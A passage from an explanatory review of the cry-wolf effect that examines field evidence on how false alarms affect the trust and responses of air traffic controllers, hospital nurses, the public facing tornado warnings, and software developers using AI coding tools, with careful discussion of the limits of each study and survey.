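*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports on a far worse system in West Africa, where experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of operation and judged 313 false. Controllers there received about one alert a day, but a true one only every five or six months. They are unlikely to treat such alerts as urgent, but two true alerts are too few to measure how quickly controllers respond to true ones.

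### Monitor alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen goes outside set limits. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, named alarm fatigue, the cry-wolf effect in hospitals, as the most common contributing factor in serious incidents involving alarms.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues ran the study *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* in a children's hospital in 2012 and 2013. They put up to six small cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Half of the 40 sessions took place in intensive care and half on a general ward.

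The researchers avoided the term "false alarm" because an alarm can be correct but useless. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reported the patient's condition, and actionable if it was valid and someone treated the patient or consulted a colleague about it, or should have. In intensive care, 95% of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1% were actionable. Across all alarms about patients' conditions, 13% were actionable in intensive care and 1% on the ward.

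This complicates any comparison with the laboratory, where an alarm is either true or false. When a monitor correctly signals that a crying child's heart is beating fast, a nurse may still have no reason to go in. She could therefore respond slowly to its alarms while fully trusting its measurements.

Bonafide and colleagues then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. For each one, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient's equipment in the previous two hours and timed how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in.

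| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: median response | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: median response | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

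This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill the child was. A nurse might respond late because she is busy with another patient, or because she has checked the child several times in the past hour and has good reason to wait. The groups with the most alarms had only 27 critical alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and these may have come from just a few children.

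A larger study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, published in 2017, did adjust for such differences. Bonafide and colleagues analysed video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer affected response time. The adjusted median was 10.4 minutes, and it varied with other things:

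- Nurses took 3.5 minutes if they had one patient and 10.6 if they had more than two.
- They took 6.3 minutes if no family member was in the room and 11.7 if one was.
- They took 1.2 minutes for an alarm that signalled a lethal heart rhythm and 10.4 for other alarms.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the same child had already had an alarm that needed action and 10.7 otherwise.
- Nurses with less than a year's experience took 4.4 minutes, and the others took 8.8.

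The simplest explanation is that workload and the patients' condition had produced the earlier result. But nurses may also have already learned so much about the alarms that two more hours made no difference. Of the 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or 1 in 235. The recordings lasted 551 hours, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, so a child's monitor gave about 21 alarms an hour. That is roughly 255 alarms per child over a 12-hour shift, about one of which needs action. A nurse who has worked there for years won't change her opinion of the monitors much after another 50 useless alarms, just as the Bayesian user with a firm starting belief barely responds to one more failure.

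Nurses in their first year responded faster than the rest, which fits this second explanation. If the cry-wolf effect develops over months, it should slow experienced nurses more. However, experienced nurses may also be better at judging which alarms can wait. The study compared different nurses and did not follow the same ones over time, so it can't show whether they respond more slowly because they trust the alarms less or because they have become more skilled.

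The effect of an earlier actionable alarm is easier to explain. A child who has needed help once is more likely to need it again, so it makes sense for nurses to respond faster. Bonafide and colleagues suspected this effect in their first paper but had too few alarms from such children to check. Their larger study found it.

According to the hospital, nurses responded to the actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and Bonafide takes this as a sign that they were very good at predicting which alarms mattered. This may be partly circular, because the first study counted an alarm as actionable if it led to treatment. If a child's oxygen dips for two minutes, a nurse who arrives after 30 seconds may treat the child, while one who arrives after ten minutes finds nothing wrong. The definition also covered alarms that staff should have acted on but didn't, which reduces the problem, but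 a reviewer can't always tell from a video what a faster nurse would have done.

Nurses' explanations suggest that they judge individual patients' alarms and not only monitors in general. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that, in observations, nurses did not respond to 67% of alarms. When they decided that an alarm needed no further assessment, common reasons were that the child was active, that this patient had a lot of false alarms, or that someone had just checked the child or was in the room. False alarms therefore influence nurses, but so does other information that a student watching a gauge in an experiment doesn't have.

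Emergency department systems record when staff confirm an alarm. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. In the busier departments, an alarm sounded about 120 times an hour. Doubling that rate would be associated with staff confirming high-severity alarms about one second later and low-severity ones 25 seconds later.

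So almost all of the extra delay occurred with the least important alarms. People treated graded alarms similarly in the chemical plant experiment. The delay is only indirect evidence about false alarms, because the researchers related it to the total number of alarms, both true and false. More alarms may just mean more patients. Confirming an alarm also takes less effort than examining the patient.

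In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before the introduction of an alarm management manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it and dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. The manual may have changed how nurses set the alarms as well as how they responded, so the gain doesn't show the effect of reducing false alarms alone.

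Response times also leave out one of the most serious reactions, turning the alarm off, because an alarm that is off has no response time to record. In two surveys of hospital staff, more than 75% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust in alarms and lead caregivers to turn them off inappropriately.

### Tornado warnings

The public has no professional duty to respond to a tornado warning, and taking shelter is more disruptive than looking through a window at a patient. In the United States, the National Weather Service issues the warnings and counts one as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Its false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false, or 100% minus the positive predictive value. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a ratio of 74% over five years.

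Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher, holding other factors in their model constant. The result held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

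Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualties that people ignored warnings, but did not observe anyone doing so. Something else might connect false alarms and casualties. For example, an area where storms are hard to see or predict could have both more false alarms and more people caught outside. The model could rule this out only if it included a good measure of every such difference between areas.

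They also found that false alarms and warning times affected casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives simply by moving the threshold for issuing warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters have since raised that threshold without becoming more skilful. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, but by his earlier estimate, the gain from fewer false alarms should roughly cancel the loss from more misses and shorter notice.

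#### From accuracy to trust to action

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to measuring trust itself. In a large regional survey, people who thought the National Weather Service's warnings were less accurate trusted the agency less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared the answers with official records and found that people's opinions of accuracy depended partly on the warnings and events they had experienced. Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022) summarise this as a chain in which more false alarms lead people to perceive more of them, which lowers trust and then the intention to respond.

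Each link in that chain is a correlation from a survey. A person who dislikes government agencies might distrust the Weather Service, remember its mistakes and say she would ignore its warnings, without any of these causing the others.

Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people in 17 counties, usually within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning there, and asked how they had responded. After the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were. Neither that perception nor trust in local weather providers significantly predicted whether people took protective action.

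People greatly underestimated the number of false alarms. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the areas. Nobody tells the public afterwards that a warning was false, and a resident who hears that the storm produced a tornado 20 miles away may well count the warning as correct. People also defined false alarms differently. About 41% of those interviewed described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, while 35% described a warning given without good cause. The first group might hear ten warnings without a tornado and not blame the forecaster for any of them.

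Yet the actual false-alarm ratio did predict behaviour. When it was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a person took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarms to protective behaviour, but urged caution in interpreting it.

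This result calls for more caution than the number of interviews suggests, because everyone in a county had the same false-alarm ratio, so the comparison rests on 17 counties. These ranged from the Bronx to rural Oklahoma, and they differed in the strength of the storm and probably in how often residents had practised sheltering. Only 11% of the sampled households took part. If false alarms change behaviour without changing people's estimate of how common they are, people may be picking up habits from their neighbours, or remembering the last few false alarms without keeping count. The counties may also have differed in some other way that the researchers did not measure.

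A later and larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found instead that neither the real false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted protective action. It used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. As in Trainor's interviews, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not follow the real ratio.

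Oddly, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to take protective action. This may be because taking action makes people more aware of false alarms. Someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more chances to notice that nothing happened than someone who sleeps through warnings. If so, a survey at one point in time can't be used to estimate how perceived false alarms affect behaviour.

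The two studies of actual false-alarm ratios have conflicting results, and neither is strong enough to rule out the other's. Lim and colleagues had five times as many participants but worked within one region. Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent event, so people had less time to forget what they had done. The casualty figures support a cry-wolf effect, but they are the least direct evidence of how people decided to respond.

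### First experience of a new system

Sales trials are a better place to look for the lasting damage that early errors might do, because potential buyers can turn a product down, whereas controllers and nurses can't choose to do without their alarms. The best-known account comes from Coverity, which sold software that searches other programs for bugs without running them. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes the company's experience with customers.

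They found that a false-report rate above about 30% easily caused trouble, and they aimed for less than 20% in their established checks. Above the 30% level, programmers began to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false ones. A programmer who distrusted the tool was also quicker to label a complicated but real bug as false, which gave her another reason to distrust it. This cycle could start even with a correct report if she didn't understand it.

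The first reports mattered far more than later ones. If the first three or so were false, customers tended to dismiss the whole tool. An obviously stupid mistake was particularly damaging because people took it as a sign that the tool was stupid, which fits the experiments on blatant mistakes. Such a mistake could also embarrass the employee who had argued for buying the tool.

Under a rule like this, the false-report rate matters more than it seems to. If each report independently has a 20% chance of being false, the first three will all be false for about 8 customers in 1,000. At 30% the number rises to 27, and at 50% to 125. The real numbers may be higher, because a single misunderstanding about a customer's code can produce many false reports together.

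This is a seller's account of many trials, without a controlled comparison. Customers who saw three false reports at the start probably had code that the tool handled badly, and so would have seen more false reports later. Bessey and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the damage came from the timing of the false reports. But their customers could give up on the tool for good, which participants in laboratory experiments on timing can rarely do.

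The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 and pulls it up if it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with fighter pilots from the first year of a longer project. Pilots generally trusted the system, although many kept a healthy scepticism. They tended to attribute its faults to hardware, and stories of pilots it had saved strengthened their trust.

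A hardware fault gives a pilot a reason to think that the system's decisions are still sound, much as the update notice gave people a reason to disregard an AI's earlier mistakes. The interviews can't show whether early faults would have harmed trust more without the rescues, because every pilot could hear about both. The researchers also couldn't compare pilots who had seen many needless activations with similar pilots who had seen none.

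Baggage screening lacks even this kind of evidence. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) tested automated aids for subway security on 18 graduate students in a simulated task, and notes that research on such aids has mainly taken place in laboratories.

### Why the records differ from the experiments

The records support one general laboratory finding, that people respond less readily to alarms they expect to be useless. They give less support to the idea that false alarms make people miss true ones. Controllers and nurses often seem to ignore false alarms while still responding to true ones, as a designer would want.

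Controllers and nurses can check an alarm against other evidence. A controller sees both aircraft on the radar, and a nurse knows which child was recovering well ten minutes ago. A family that hears a tornado siren at night has much less evidence to check it against. If checking protects people from the cry-wolf effect, the effect should be stronger for tornado warnings than for conflict alerts, and the casualty study suggests that it is. But this is only a plausible explanation, because so few settings have been studied and Lim and colleagues found no effect at all.

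Low base rates also limit the records, because they leave researchers few true alarms to study. The 2017 hospital study had 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours of video. A cry-wolf effect that caused nurses to miss one true alarm in 100 could matter a great deal across a country's hospitals, but that sample is too small to detect it.

Almost no field studies compare false alarms with misses. A monitor records the time of each alarm but records nothing when it misses an event, so researchers have to learn of misses from another source. Ripberger and colleagues could identify misses because a tornado that arrives without a warning leaves damage, but they measured only what people thought about accuracy in general and what they said they would do. The records therefore can't show whether nurses would lose more trust in their monitors after a miss than after a false alarm.

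The effect of timing would be easier to study, because hospitals regularly install new monitors and change the limits at which they sound. If a hospital introduced tighter limits in some wards from the first day and in others six months later, researchers could follow the same nurses over time and see whether having more false alarms early on still slowed their responses once the number of false alarms was equal across wards.

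## Surveys and reported cases from AI users

Much of the evidence on people who use AI to write text or code comes from surveys, in which they describe their own trust and habits, rather than from direct observation, such as filming how long nurses take to answer an alarm. Software developers are useful to survey because they can often discover an AI's mistakes by running the code it wrote.

### Trust and use among developers

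Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year and has asked about AI since 2023. According to its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023. Use has grown every year since, but trust in the tools' accuracy fell between 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% (new wording) |
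| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| View AI tools unfavourably | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43% | 33% | new question |
| Distrust their accuracy | 31% | 46% | new question |

The trust figures come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the distrust figures from a Stack Overflow press release (2025). The 2026 usage figure is derived from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, which reports that 17.2% of developers use no AI tools. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives a different fall in trust, from 40% to 29%, possibly because it covers a different group of respondents. The drop was 10 or 11 percentage points, depending on the source.

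Stack Overflow notes in its discussion of students' answers that the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which changed how responses were distributed. This can make trust appear to fall, but it is unlikely to explain most of the change in trust. In 2024, 43% trusted AI's accuracy and 31% distrusted it. The remaining 26% did neither, compared with only 21% in 2025. If people had simply moved to a neutral answer, distrust should have fallen along with trust, but it rose by 15 points.

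How the survey recruits its sample is a bigger problem. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives 49,009 responses for 2025, collected between 29 May and 23 June. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow recruits these volunteers mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A developer who gets good answers from AI has less reason to visit the site, so is less likely to see the survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited less for simple questions. The survey may therefore lose some of AI's most satisfied users each year, which would lower the average trust it measures even if nobody's opinion changed.

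A change in where respondents live could also affect the average, because trust varies greatly between countries. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany, according to Stack Overflow. But this could hardly explain a 10-point fall by itself, because even if German respondents had replaced Indian ones, about 29% of the whole sample would have had to change. Trust also depends on more than a tool's errors, since it differs between India and Germany even though developers in both can use many of the same tools.

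### A new question in 2026

The 2026 survey collected 30,903 responses between 23 June and 5 August, according to Libnanews' *Developers*. It asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents (systems that carry out several steps of a task by themselves) as part of their workflow. Stack Overflow (2026) reports these answers from 14,304 people:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
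| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. It reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year", by adding up the four answers that begin "I trust it". A developer who said in 2025 that she distrusted AI's accuracy could have chosen the first of those answers in 2026 without changing her mind. If only the two answers about "many tasks" count as trust, the 2026 figure is 23%, which is lower than any published figure for 2025.

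The most popular answer also describes a situation that requires little trust, because a developer who can easily check the output faces little uncertainty or risk. So the 48% is better evidence of when developers are willing to depend on AI than of how reliable they think it is.

Developers' choice of tasks fits this caution. Stack Overflow reports that they mostly use AI to write code in areas they know (67%) and to find bugs (61%), while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. Familiar code is easier to check, and a mistake in a running system does more damage.

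### Nearly correct answers

In its 2025 survey, Stack Overflow asked developers for the first time what frustrated them about AI. The most common complaint was answers that are "almost right, but not quite". ADTmag reports that 66% chose this complaint and 45.2% complained that debugging AI-generated code takes too long, but Stack Overflow's summary of the results gives 45% for nearly correct answers and 66% for time spent fixing them. Its press release, like ADTmag, gives 45% for debugging time, so the summary probably swapped the two figures.

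A program that crashes at once wastes a few minutes, while one that gives a wrong total only in leap years may take a day to fix. The crash may still put the user off the tool more because it is a blatant mistake, as in the experiments by Müller-Trede and colleagues.

The question about frustrations was new, so the survey can't show whether nearly correct answers became more common as trust fell. They may have frustrated just as many developers in 2024.

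Two other surveys suggest that checking and correcting AI output is common. ITHome's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, a Chinese news report, covers a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In it, 58% said they spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. Yet 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* describes a survey by Sonar in which 61% agreed that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable. Sonar sells code-review tools, so it has an interest in this result.

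The JetBrains survey also found that 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. This may be because beginners write worse code, but they may also miss more of the AI's mistakes, like the novices in the insect experiment.

### How use can rise while trust falls

Trust and dependence can move in opposite directions because a tool doesn't have to be right very often to save time. Suppose a developer needs an hour to write a function by hand. She can get a draft from an AI and check it in 15 minutes, and if it is wrong, she discards it and writes the function herself. The AI saves her time on average as long as fewer than 75% of its drafts are wrong. If she learned that half of them were wrong, she could trust the AI much less and still have good reason to use it every day.

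Nearly correct drafts weaken this argument because they take longer to check. If checking takes 40 minutes, the AI saves time only when fewer than a third of its drafts are wrong. The calculation also depends on her finding every mistake. If she doesn't, she may go on using a tool that does her more harm than good.

Developers don't always check AI code as carefully as their stated distrust would suggest. In Sonar's survey of 1,149 developers, 96% did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but ITPro reports that fewer than half reviewed it before adding it to a project. *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a Tech Trenches blog post by a manager of software teams, gives the result more precisely, saying that 48% fully agreed that they always checked AI code first. The other 52% may include developers who usually check. The result still shows that developers can distrust AI code and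 use it unchecked, particularly since 38% said it took more effort to review than a colleague's code.

Some of the growth in use may also have little to do with developers' own opinions. Two-thirds of developers in the JetBrains survey said most people who write code at their organisation already used AI tools. Developers may use a tool because colleagues or managers expect them to, without trusting it more.

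Surveys of the general public show a similar combination of worry and use, but they provide less evidence about errors. Tech Trenches cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a Gallup survey from a month earlier in which 52% of American workers used AI at work at least a few times a year. These may not be the same people. Even if Pew and Gallup had questioned the same group, as few as 4% could have both worried about AI and used it at work. People can also worry about AI's effect on their jobs without having seen it make a mistake.

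### Why yearly surveys cannot identify the cause

Stack Overflow surveys a different set of volunteers each year, so a fall in average trust doesn't show that anyone lost trust. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 developers use AI, and 30 of those 60 trust it. The next year the company tells 20 sceptical colleagues to use it too, and only 2 of them trust it. Now 32 of the 80 users trust AI, so the share has dropped from 50% to 40%, even though nobody changed their mind and the AI may have made no new errors.

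Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI in 2025, compared with 30% of weekly users. This difference alone doesn't show how experience with AI affects trust. Daily users may have learned where AI works well, but trust may also lead people to use AI more. DORA, a research team at Google, found that developers who trust generative AI use it more. People who saw many errors may also have cut back or stopped, leaving a more trusting group of daily users.

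Early errors could matter in the same way. Yepis, an analyst quoted in TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow*, an article on the 2025 survey, suggested that developers who don't use AI may be reacting to a steep learning curve or "subpar early experiences". Avoiding AI because of bad early experiences would be an example of the hot stove effect. This is only a guess, and to test it the survey would need questions about when former users saw errors and when they quit. Even then, someone who stopped using AI years ago might remember one ridiculous answer and forget the good ones before it.

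A better study would follow the same developers for a year, recording errors as the developers found them and their trust ratings each week. Researchers could then check whether trust fell after errors or had already been falling. They would also need to record model updates, since news of an update can raise trust by itself.

### Individual workplaces and unnoticed errors

In the Tech Trenches post, the manager writes that he has supervised thousands of AI coding sessions across his teams. He reports that very little breaks when his teams review the output and enforce their specifications, but skipping the review lets through bad code, such as code that ignores the specification or uses outdated functions. His solution is to check the AI's work, and his teams continue to use AI.

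This is one manager's impression, not backed by a count of errors or a measure of trust. He also says that only a minority of critics of AI code can point to a specific failure. If he is right, some of the distrust in surveys comes from what people have heard rather than from errors they have seen. However, developers fix many small mistakes without writing them down, so critics who can't name one may still have seen some.

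According to Libnanews, Uber reported in August 2026 that it assigned more than 70% of its requests for code changes to AI agents, while planning for people to approve some of the work or take it over. The requests vary greatly in size, so the figure doesn't mean that agents do 70% of the programming. The report is evidence that a company can depend heavily on AI while keeping human checks. It doesn't show whether Uber's engineers trust the agents, whether errors led the company to keep those checks, or how many other companies do the same.

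Accounts like these, and users' complaints in general, probably overrepresent false alarms, because misses are harder to notice. Suppose an AI reviewer gives a developer 8 false alarms and misses 8 real bugs in a month. She investigates every alarm, so she discovers all the false ones. If only 2 of the missed bugs cause visible trouble that month, she will know of 8 false alarms but just 2 misses.

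Complaints about nearly correct code have the same limitation, because developers can complain only about the errors they eventually find. To get a fairer count, a company could plant known bugs in a copy of its code and see how many the AI reviewer missed. It could also ask developers to rate their trust before and after learning the result, to test how they react to misses they would otherwise never have noticed.
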